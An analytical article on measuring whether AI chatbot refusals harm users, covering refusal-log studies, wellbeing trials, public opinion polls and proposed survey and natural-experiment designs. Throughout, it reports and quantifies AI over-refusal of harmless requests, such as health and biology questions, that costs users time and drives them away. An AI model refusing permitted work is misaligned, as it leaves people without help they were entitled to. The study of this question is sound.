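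The logs covered 15 models, and 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 had the largest drop, and a version released in January 2024 had a drop of about 10 points. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample with extra risky prompts.

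These estimates often differ greatly from a simple count. With the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. After adjustment the gap was only 3 points, which could have been chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so most of the departures that the simple count attributed to refusals would have happened anyway. A survey that asks people whether they left after a refusal can overstate the effect of refusals for the same reason.

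The method assumes that, once the prompts are matched or adjusted for, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A feature of the wording that the adjustment missed could break that assumption. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. For six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal, while a weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

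It is also unclear whether sending another message is good or bad for the user. In one set of chats with GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, although the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev's system found that in 78% of the messages sent after a refusal in those chats, users repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Stopping is equally ambiguous, because Marta would have stopped chatting when she found the leaflet, and so would someone who gave up on getting help.

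The logs came from research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the effect sizes to consumer products. The study also measured only whether a user sent one more message, so it can't show how many people cancelled a subscription or abandoned a project.

A company could settle more of this by randomly varying refusals among its customers and following them for months. According to Kireyev, nobody had measured how many users a refusal drives away on any production model. Kireyev says such tests are difficult because a developer would have to answer some risky prompts that its policy requires it to refuse, and because businesses that use the model through a programming interface can't change how it refuses. The first reason is much weaker for requests that the developer already considers harmless, such as basic biology questions.

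None of these studies randomly assigned refusals and then measured whether people finished their work or how they felt a month later, which are the outcomes the GPT-4o survey's most serious claims are about.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies, one of which was a trial that measured ChatGPT users' wellbeing over several weeks but did not vary refusals. Duchesne and Xu object that the studies lacked a baseline from before people began using AI.

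The concern is reasonable. Suppose a lonely man starts talking to ChatGPT for company, and researchers first survey him a year later. They will find that he is lonely and uses ChatGPT heavily, but they won't know which came first.

The objection works well against the first study. OpenAI's *Affective Use Study* combines an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of some users. The researchers observed people who had already decided how much to use ChatGPT and what to use it for. A baseline from before these people started using it would have helped show whether their use came before the outcomes linked to it, though other changes in their lives could still have caused the link.

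The second study was a randomised controlled trial with nearly 1,000 participants. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* explains that they were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The trial compared nine combinations of conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal) and mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice). Participants also completed a survey at the start, so the trial did have a baseline, although many may already have been using AI by then.

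Random assignment largely answers the objection here. With 1,000 people in nine groups, each group has about 110. If 30% of all participants had used ChatGPT heavily before the trial, each group would contain an average of 33 heavy users, and usually between 23 and 43. Earlier use would therefore be unlikely to explain a large difference between the text and engaging-voice groups. The researchers would not need to know how anyone had felt before first using AI.

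The trial's results for voice were mixed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) reports that the effects of voice depended on factors such as a person's initial emotional state and total time using ChatGPT. The starting survey was useful for taking initial emotional state into account, even though it was not a baseline from before participants used AI.

The objection still applies to the trial's best-known finding, which was not about the randomised conditions. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes but chose how much longer to continue, so loneliness could have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the trial's researchers,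 cautions against firm conclusions about the effects of greater use.

The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. A baseline from before AI would only partly solve this, since people's lives change for many reasons. A group without access to a chatbot would work better. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) came a little closer. For five weeks, the researchers encouraged 89 people to use AI for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others carried on as usual. But the second group could keep using AI, so the study compared more use with ordinary use.

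Neither the OpenAI analysis nor the MIT trial tested what happens when a chatbot refuses, switches models or is withdrawn, so they can't confirm or refute the GPT-4o survey's claims about routing and withdrawal. The survey's baseline from before GPT-4o relied on respondents' memories.

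## Representative polls: what the public wants and what polls miss

Everyone in the MIT trial used ChatGPT, and the GPT-4o survey's main results came from current or former GPT-4o users. But in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they didn't use AI chatbots. Non-users vote, and many have firm views about what a chatbot should be able to do, but campaign surveys and usage logs leave them out.

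Representative polls draw or weight a sample to match a defined population, such as all adults. Their results seem at first to contradict the campaigners. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reports a January poll of 1,133 US adult citizens. When asked whether AI tools should be allowed to provide medical information without giving a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan, 54% said no and 27% said yes.

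### Random samples and opt-in panels

In a random-sample poll, the pollster picks people by chance from a list that covers the population. The 1,002 registered voters in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) came from a national voter file, and interviewers spoke to about three quarters of them by phone. Pew Research Center keeps a standing panel, recruited to give adults across the country a chance of selection. People can still decline to take part in either, so some self-selection remains.

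YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. It selects a group of them to resemble the population, then weights their answers by traits such as age, education, region and past votes. Panelists also select themselves, but the bias is probably much smaller than in a survey shared under #keep4o, because they joined a general survey panel and nobody could enter the January poll through a link on a complaints forum.

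Both kinds of poll come with a margin of error, which covers the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of 1,133 people, it would be 2.9 percentage points either way. YouGov reports 3.9 because weighting makes a sample less precise. Its lightest weight was 0.052 and its heaviest 6.564, so one respondent counted 126 times as much as another. A standard approximation gives the number of equally weighted people who would be as informative:

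effective sample size = n / (1 + s²)

Here n is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of the weights, which average 1. YouGov's s was 0.872, so its poll of 1,133 people was about as precise as a random sample of 644, which has a margin of error of 3.9 points.

This margin is a fair guide to an opt-in panel's accuracy only if the panel's members think like other people of the same age, education and so on. That is doubtful for questions about AI, because people who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology. In YouGov's April poll, *AI Usage* (2026), 31% said they never used AI tools, whereas Pew found that 51% didn't use chatbots. The 20-point gap is far too large for the margins of error to explain, though some of it probably comes from the wording, since "AI tools" covers more than chatbots.

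### What the public would allow

YouGov's January respondents distinguished sharply between uses.

| What AI tools might do | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Provide medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 18% |
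| Provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 62% | 19% |
| Provide instructions for making weapons | 7% | 81% | 10% |
| Give instructions for or encourage self-harm | 4% | 88% | 7% |

The balance of opinion on medical information probably holds even if the panel is quite biased. For equal numbers of supporters and opponents to produce this result, opponents would have to be twice as likely as supporters to end up in the weighted sample, and an online panel seems more likely to over-represent supporters. YouGov asked the question again in April and got identical results, 54% and 27%. This suggests that opinion was steady, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same kind of panel with the same weighting could produce the same error twice.

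It is harder to say what the 54% were objecting to. "Medical information" covers both the causes of hay fever and what to do about chest pain, and YouGov gave no examples. Opposition was only eight points higher for definitive diagnoses, so many respondents may not have distinguished much between informing and diagnosing. The question also didn't say whether the ban would come from the law or the company, or what the tool should do instead. Someone who answered "should not be allowed" might still think it unreasonable for Fable 5 to refuse a question about hay fever.

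Support for restrictions extends beyond the United States. In *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025) surveyed 33 countries for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. YouGov and its partners did the fieldwork in October 2024, and Latham's article on the think tank's website puts the sample at over 52,000 people. The Future of Free Speech's (2025) summary reports strong support for letting governments and technology companies restrict generative AI tools. For social media, larger shares wanted no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone.

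*People want AI regulation* is a more detailed article by the think tank's executive director for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of deepfakes of politicians. In the United States, according to Reason, 21.5% approved of such deepfakes and 53% supported government regulation of AI-generated speech.

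The think tank's director argues against such restrictions, so the think tank had no obvious reason to exaggerate their popularity. But these questions were about offensive and deceptive content, and people who want AI to refuse to make a deepfake may still want it to answer a biology student's question. The survey also doesn't show that people are stricter with AI than with human speakers. Majorities in all 33 countries supported free speech in general, but support also fell for human statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion.

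### Polls from campaigning groups

Groups on both sides of the argument about AI restrictions commission polls, and a representative sample doesn't make their questions fair. For *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that wants stronger safeguards for children, polled 2,000 voting-age Americans with YouGov. The poll asked whether Congress should put first stopping states from passing AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails to keep children safe from AI. The question gave addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide as examples of the harm.

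Ninety per cent chose the guardrails. The institute published its wording and randomised the order of the options, which is good practice. But the wording presented guardrails as protecting children and the alternative as benefiting companies. Respondents read nothing about the harm guardrails might cause, such as a chatbot turning away a teenager who asks about abuse at home.

FIRE's polling has the opposite slant. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) describes a January poll of 1,000 Americans, in which 92% called it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. That includes about a third of the sample who said only "somewhat". FIRE's chief research adviser concluded that Americans "reject the false choice between regulating AI and protecting free speech". But as FIRE describes it, the question asked about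 something nearly everyone values, without mentioning any downside or asking respondents to choose between free speech and regulation.

If both headline figures are right, at least 82% of Americans agree with both groups. So neither figure can show what people would want when protecting children conflicts with protecting speech.

Questions that make people choose produce results much closer than nine to one. In a FIRE poll from May 2025, about 47% put free speech in politics first, even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content, and 41% put protection from misinformation first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) of 2,076 registered voters. Fifty-eight per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating the use of chatbots, and 24% worried more that it would go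 too far. Both results lean towards the sponsor's position.

### The question pollsters haven't asked

No known poll from 2026 asked a representative sample of chatbot users whether chatbots refuse too much. The closest questions were about social media and young people's use of chatbots. YouGov's January poll asked whether social media platforms were too strict about the content people post, and 7% said they were, while 56% said they weren't strict enough. It didn't ask the same question about AI tools. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, found that 69% wanted stricter regulation of how chatbots interact with young people and 6% wanted looser rules. Respondents could answer that question without having any view on refusals to adults.

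Pew Research Center asked 2,502 people who don't use chatbots why not, and gave them five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. The other two options were not knowing how to use chatbots and fear of being judged. Someone who had given up on ChatGPT because it kept refusing her requests would have found no option that fit, and would probably have chosen lack of interest.

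Pew also asked users whether chatbots helped or hurt their productivity. About 61% said they helped and 9% said they hurt. Refusals could account for some of the 9%, but so could wrong answers and wasted time. Because Pew asked for an overall verdict, someone who had lost a day's work to a refusal might still truthfully say that chatbots helped a lot.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Its "reasons for declining" are people's reasons for not using AI for a particular kind of task. For companionship, the most common reason was distrust; for personal advice, it was worry about data; for creative work, it was a preference for doing the job oneself; and for information, coding and work, it was cost. Zou reports no question about refusals or filters, and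 the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using AI more than a month earlier.

Zou calls the sample representative, but drew it from Prolific's opt-in panel and weighted it to match AI users by age and education. With that weighting, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. When Zou weighted the same answers to match all US adults, the share dropped to 52%, a change of more than the margin of error. Anyone polling people about refusals would also have to choose a target population, and the margin of error wouldn't show whether they had chosen the wrong one.

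Complaints about refusals did appear in the other survey. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums and professional networks. Respondents chose to take part, so it isn't a representative poll, but they came to rate chatbots in general, not to protest about one. Near the end, they could describe the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models in their own words. Of 170 answers, 38 were about made-up information and 26 (15.3%) were about censorship, which included over-refusals and blocked creative work.

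Those 26 people raised the subject without seeing it on a list of answers, which makes their complaints more convincing. But the researchers worded the question as if everyone had a frustration, and they did not test whether independent coders would sort the answers the same way. Awan and colleagues say the counts are rough signs of what was on people's minds, not estimates of prevalence.

Their evidence on switching is weaker. They asked people which chatbot they had switched from, but not why. Users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, at 3.69 out of 5. This is consistent with strict models pushing some users towards looser ones, but only 26 people rated Grok, and only six had switched to it as their main chatbot.

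### Opinions and experiences

A poll in which most people want restrictions and a survey in which users report harm from them can both be accurate, because the poll measures opinions about what should be allowed and the survey collects accounts of what happened to people. For example, Marta might report in the survey that she lost forty minutes when a chatbot declined her question about painkillers, while her 80-year-old neighbour, who has never used ChatGPT, might tell YouGov that AI tools shouldn't give medical information.

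People like the neighbour make up much of any sample of adults. Roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Only 20% of adults get medical advice from chatbots, so a refusal to give that advice doesn't directly affect the other 80%. Even if everyone in that 20% wanted chatbots to answer medical questions, YouGov could still find 54% opposed. YouGov published its results by age, income and party, among other traits, but not by whether people used AI for their health, so we don't know how those users answered.

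Some users may also support the restriction. In YouGov's April poll, 30% had used AI for health advice, another 22% would consider it, and 54% opposed AI giving medical information. These figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% seem to oppose medical information from AI but have used it for health advice or would consider doing so. The margins of error are wide enough, however, that there may be no overlap. A nurse, for example, might use AI because she trusts herself to spot a bad answer, but support the restriction because she doubts that her patients could.

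Non-users also have a stake in some refusals, because someone who never uses a chatbot can still be hurt by a person who used one to build a weapon. Their opinions therefore belong in any decision about whether refusals do more good than harm. But the poll questions mentioned neither Marta's lost time nor the accidents that a refusal might prevent, so the answers don't show how people would weigh one against the other. Majority opinion also can't establish whether a refusal harmed a particular user.

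### A harm that affects one adult in 1,000

Suppose pollsters did ask about harm. Pew found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. If refusals had seriously harmed one in 100 of those people, they would have harmed one adult in 1,000, or roughly 270,000 Americans. A poll the size of YouGov's would contain about one of them. The chance that it would contain none is:

(1 − 0.001)^1,133 ≈ 0.32

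About another third of such polls would find exactly one case. The rest would find two or more, which would put the estimated rate at nearly twice its true level or higher. A larger sample helps, and so does interviewing only chatbot users, who are about half of adults.

| People interviewed | Expected number of harmed people | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,133 adults, as in YouGov's January poll | 1.1 | 32% |
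| 1,133 chatbot users | 2.3 | 10% |
| 5,119 adults, as in Pew's February survey | 5.1 | 0.6% |

If none of the 1,133 people in a representative poll reported serious harm from refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26% (at 95% confidence), or some 700,000 American adults. A company could then truthfully announce that the poll had found no one seriously harmed, even if that many people had been.

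Weighting makes a single case even less informative. If the one harmed respondent had YouGov's heaviest weight, the poll would put the rate at 0.58%, almost six times the true rate. With the lightest weight, it would put the rate at about 0.005%, a twentieth of the true rate.

False reports of harm could outnumber true ones, because some people click the wrong box, misread the question or answer as a joke. If refusals had seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 adults, and 1% of unharmed respondents wrongly said they had been seriously harmed, a poll of 1,133 people would contain about ten false reports for each true one, and the harm would look about 11 times as common as it was. Interviewing more people wouldn't fix this. A random sample of 100,000 adults would contain about 100 true reports and 1,000 false ones.

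## Designing a study that could measure the harm

A study that linked people's survey answers to their chatbot logs could catch many false reports and connect refusals to their consequences. A pollster can't check whether someone who reports serious harm from a refusal was ever refused, but the company that runs the chatbot can, because its logs record refusals. The survey answers are still needed because the logs don't show what happened after a refusal.

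### The cost as a product

For one safeguard over one week:

cost = harmless requests × share refused × chance that a refusal causes harm × average severity

The study should count only harm that an answer would have avoided, such as Marta's lost forty minutes. The safeguard's net benefit is the harm it prevents minus the harm its refusals cause.

| Term | Evidence that could supply it | What is public |
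|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Logs, with people labelling a sample | No known count by subject |
| Share refused | The same labelled logs; outside tests | A few company figures and small tests |
| Chance of harm | Surveys linked to logs, with a comparison group; experiments | No known figure for any current chatbot |
| Severity | Interviews, diaries, work or health records | Individual accounts, but no average |
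| Harm prevented | Investigations of blocked users; studies of injuries or crimes before and after a change | No known figure |

One shortcut is to assume how much harm a refusal does instead of measuring it. *UtilityBench* (2026) bases the penalty for a wrong answer on its consequences but assigns the same penalty to every unnecessary refusal. A fixed penalty makes models easy to compare, but it can't tell us how much harm refusals do, because it treats refusing a question about hay fever the same as refusing one from a person in crisis.

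### An estimate with assumed numbers

A hypothetical chatbot receives about ten million harmless health questions a week. The figures below are also invented, and severity is measured in lost time.

| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 9 million | 11 million | 1.2 |
| Share refused | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |
| Chance that a refusal causes harm | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| Average time lost when it does | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 |
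| Total time lost | 225 hours | 176,000 hours | 782 |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from uncertainty about the chance of harm. If the company learned the exact refusal rate, the estimates would still differ by a factor of about 200. If it narrowed its estimate of the chance of harm to between 5% and 10%, they would differ by a factor of 39. A self-selected survey couldn't narrow that estimate enough, because nobody knows the response ratio.

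Average time lost also hides rare, serious harms. If one refusal in 100,000 led to a serious injury, and we counted each injury as 10,000 lost hours, injuries would add between 4,500 and 22,000 hours. That is 20 times the entire low estimate, so a study needs to measure serious harm separately.

The harm prevented is even less certain. Suppose people send this chatbot between 1,000 and 10,000 dangerous requests a week and the safeguard blocks 90% of them. If between one block in 10,000 and one in 100 prevents an injury, the safeguard saves between 900 and 900,000 hours. After subtracting the cost, its net effect is between a loss of 197,000 hours and a gain of 895,000, so we wouldn't know whether it did more good than harm.

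Refusal rates alone can't show whether extra refusals are worthwhile. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that when requests came with an image, three models refused 23 to 51 percentage points more of the borderline harmless ones and 5 to 18 points more of the harmful ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, the extra refusals are worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least roughly 280 to 670 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, depending on the model. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to between 2,800 and 6,800 times. The threshold depends mainly on how common harmful requests are, which the study didn't measure.

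Researchers can sometimes observe a step towards prevention, such as seeking help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) evaluates a redesigned warning that pointed people towards help. The researchers compared languages that had the new warning with languages that didn't, and tracked daily traffic to helplines. In some countries they could count only the visitors who came from Google's notice, but in Canada they had to count everyone who reached the helpline's page. People who seek help may still offend, but seeking help is a closer measure of prevention than the number of blocked searches.

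### A survey linked to the logs

Few people complain, so counting complaints would be simpler but would miss most bad experiences. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director, told Mark Zuckerberg in a 2021 email that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the previous seven days, but only 1% of those had reported it to the company (Bejar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*).

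Inviting everyone doesn't produce a random sample either, because people choose whether to take part. In December 2025, Anthropic invited all Claude.ai account holders to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, while 10.8% worried that it was too agreeable or permissive. Participants raised these concerns in answer to an open question, but someone can worry about restrictions without having met a refusal.

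OpenAI has come closer to the necessary design. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) offered a pop-up survey to a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and to a group of very heavy users. They linked all 4,076 responses to account identifiers. For the heavy users, they also compared answers with labels that software had assigned to conversations, so nobody had to read the chats. The pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones, and people could ignore it. None of the 11 questions was about refusals. Two asked people to predict whether they would be upset if they lost access or if ChatGPT's "personality" changed.

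Researchers studying refusals could start by picking users at random and asking permission to send them short surveys and link the answers to their logs. They should ask before anything has gone wrong, because people who have just met a refusal may be unusually eager to agree. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar precaution. When Scale AI interrupts users' chats to ask them to compare two models, they can skip the comparison before seeing either response. This stops the responses from affecting who takes part, but it doesn't make the participants typical, and 88.6% of Scale AI's users had a college degree.

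Over the following months, the researchers survey some participants within an hour of a refusal and others within an hour of a similar request that the chatbot answered. Both groups get the same questions, such as whether they got what they needed, what they did next and how long it took. No question mentions refusals. The researchers survey both groups again a week later to find slower consequences and any changes of mind.

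If 8% of people lose at least half an hour after a refusal and 3% do after an answer to a similar request, then about 5% of refusals caused such a loss, provided the two groups of requests were alike. The best matches are near-identical prompts with different outcomes, like those Kireyev compared. Labelling refusals by the same method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so a company could search for such matches cheaply.

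To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 320 completed surveys in each group. For a serious harm that affected 0.2% of one group and 0.1% of the other, they would need about 23,500 in each, and probably only a provider could collect that many.

The researchers also randomise the wording. Half of each group might see "Did you get what you needed?" and the other half "Did anything stop you from getting what you needed?" If the two versions gave very different results, the exact percentages would be unreliable. To avoid missing people who have stopped asking for help, the researchers also survey another group at random times and ask whether they recently needed help but decided not to ask.

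Many people won't answer, so the researchers pick some of them at random and offer a payment or a shorter form. For example, suppose the researchers invite 1,000 people after a refusal, and 100 reply, of whom 20% report harm. The researchers then pick 90 of the other 900 at random and persuade them all to reply, and 5% report harm. The combined estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%, about a third of the original 20%. In practice, some of the 90 still wouldn't reply, but the provider can check whether those people retried their requests or cancelled their subscriptions more often than those who did reply.

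Linking survey answers to chats creates a privacy risk. Anthropic stores its interviews for up to five years but separates them from user IDs when its staff review them. A study of refusals could use software to match each answer to the right log entry, then separate the matched records from user IDs when researchers review them.

Before collecting data, the researchers publish their definitions, their main comparison and a date for releasing the results, favorable or not. Without that commitment, a company can keep an awkward result private. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a deposition that the company doesn't share survey results "in general" and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Self-reports do have problems, but researchers could check some of them against linked logs.

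### When a safeguard changes

A company can also vary the safeguard itself. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The researchers measured what people did on the site, not how they felt, and suggested that future studies ask people about their experiences as they happen. A trial of refusals would need to measure both what users do and how they feel.

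If no company will run a trial, researchers can look for a natural experiment, in which a safeguard changes for some users but not others. They compare the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

A study could use Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter to measure the harm from refusals. Suppose surveys had been running since before the update, and the share of biology students who finished the task they brought to Fable rose from 60% to 75% after it. Suppose the share rose from 78% to 83% among mathematics students, whose questions the filter rarely blocked. The estimated effect of the update would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

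This comparison assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the update. Mathematics students are a sensible choice because they return to classes at about the same time as biology students. The result would still be wrong if biology students were already improving faster, which earlier surveys could reveal. It would also be wrong if the update brought back biology students who had given up on Fable and who had easier questions, but following the same people throughout would avoid this second problem.

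Other changes could affect the two groups differently. Anthropic began charging many subscribers extra for Fable on 8 July and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Limiting the study to the period between these changes leaves 30 days before the update and 25 after it.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers a more sudden change in access to study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed the daily output of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. After the ban, less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity in Italy. Some Italians probably got round the ban with a VPN, which hides a user's location, so the effect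 on those who lost access may have been larger. A survey recruited among people angry about the ban would probably have missed the less experienced users who did better without ChatGPT.

A study of refusals should also check whether people got their work done, not only whether they got an answer, because AI help doesn't always improve results. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the petitions' language changed but their results didn't improve.

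When a change affects everyone at once, researchers can only compare trends before and after it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked daily topics and mood on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI around the release of GPT-5. This method can distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual shift, but it can't separate the effects of GPT-5's arrival from those of GPT-4o's removal, because both happened on the same day.

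### What outsiders can do

Researchers without access to a company's records can ask users to donate their own. ChatGPT lets people download their full history, and European data protection law gives people a right to the data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who were each paid $5. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

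Neither team set out to study refusals, but such histories could help with that. The files donated to Karnam and colleagues record the model used and run to January 2026, so they may show some of the model switches that GPT-4o users complained about. A new study could find refusals in the histories, show donors those chats as a reminder, and ask what they did next.

People who donate their chat histories are a selected group too. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible participants finished and donated their ChatGPT history. A follow-up with those 767 collected 425 histories, or 15% of the original group. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, donors could also choose which conversations to share. People may be least willing to share chats about suicide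 or abuse, where a refusal could matter most.

Privacy limits what researchers can do with the files. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a script remove names and contact details on the donor's own device before upload. Karnam and colleagues didn't collect the profile file and plan to delete the data within three years of finishing. But an illness, a job and a town mentioned in separate chats may still identify someone, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies that kind of risk in the histories of 1,057 donors. Chats also contain details about people who never consented, such as Marta's father.

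Once researchers cut the link between donor and data, they no longer know whose history is whose. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that, for this reason, the researchers couldn't delete a history on request. They also couldn't go back to ask someone about a particular refusal.

A browser extension can collect chats as they happen. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used one to record consenting participants' chats for a week and then show them warnings about risky responses for another week. The study combined these records with surveys before and after. A similar extension could detect a refusal and show the user questions about it within minutes, without the AI provider's help.

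Disability organisations and professional bodies can help researchers reach people whom a random sample would barely include. A charity that emails 4,000 members knows how many it invited and can remind those who don't reply, which is impossible with an open link. The results would describe the charity's members, not all disabled users. Researchers should also invite many more people than they need, since most of the users surveyed by Tang and colleagues had not encountered a refusal while seeking support.

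A partnership with a provider gives outsiders better data but not necessarily control over it. In the study by Phang and colleagues, MIT researchers advised on the survey questions, while OpenAI's staff analysed the platform data. This kept the chats inside the company, but readers have to trust OpenAI's analysis. Ideally, the outsiders would choose the sample and run their own code on the company's systems. Regulators can measure bad experiences without such an agreement. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) cites the UK's online experience tracker as an example of doing this from outside the platforms.

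### A better community survey

A group like Duchesne and Xu's could improve its next survey for a few hundred pounds. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) tested their questions on 32 people before surveying ChatGPT users through social media and forums. They added paid participants from Prolific to reach people less involved in AI, and ended up with 526 usable responses. The median respondent took about five minutes and the Prolific participants earned £9 an hour, so 200 paid responses would cost about £155 plus Prolific's fees.

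The group should give each recruitment route its own link and report the results separately. If 90% of people from the hashtag and 30% from the panel had lost trust, readers would see how much recruitment mattered. A pooled figure would depend on how many people came from each route.

A community survey could copy some of Meta's survey methods at no cost. Documents that Bejar released describe a survey that asked whether people had experienced a problem in the last seven days and also offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago". Without that option, people with an older grievance might have reported it as recent. The survey also separated what people had experienced from what they had heard about, which would be useful in a community that has discussed the same complaints for months. Another Meta survey, described in a document published by the Molly Rose Foundation, asked a random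 sample of Instagram users about 22 different problems. A community survey could list refusals among wrong answers, outages and price rises, so that respondents can't tell from the form which answer would help the cause.

Percentages from follow-up questions need the right denominator. Bejar told Zuckerberg in an email that 21.8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied in the past week. Bejar later explained that the figure covered only those who had already reported some bad experience. If half of the age group had reported one, about 11% of the whole group would have been bullied.

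The group could also sign people up now, before a provider announces the next retirement or stricter filter. Participants would record each week what they used the chatbot for, whether it worked and how they were doing. When a change came, the group would have a baseline that didn't depend on memory, and participants who used a different model could serve as a comparison.
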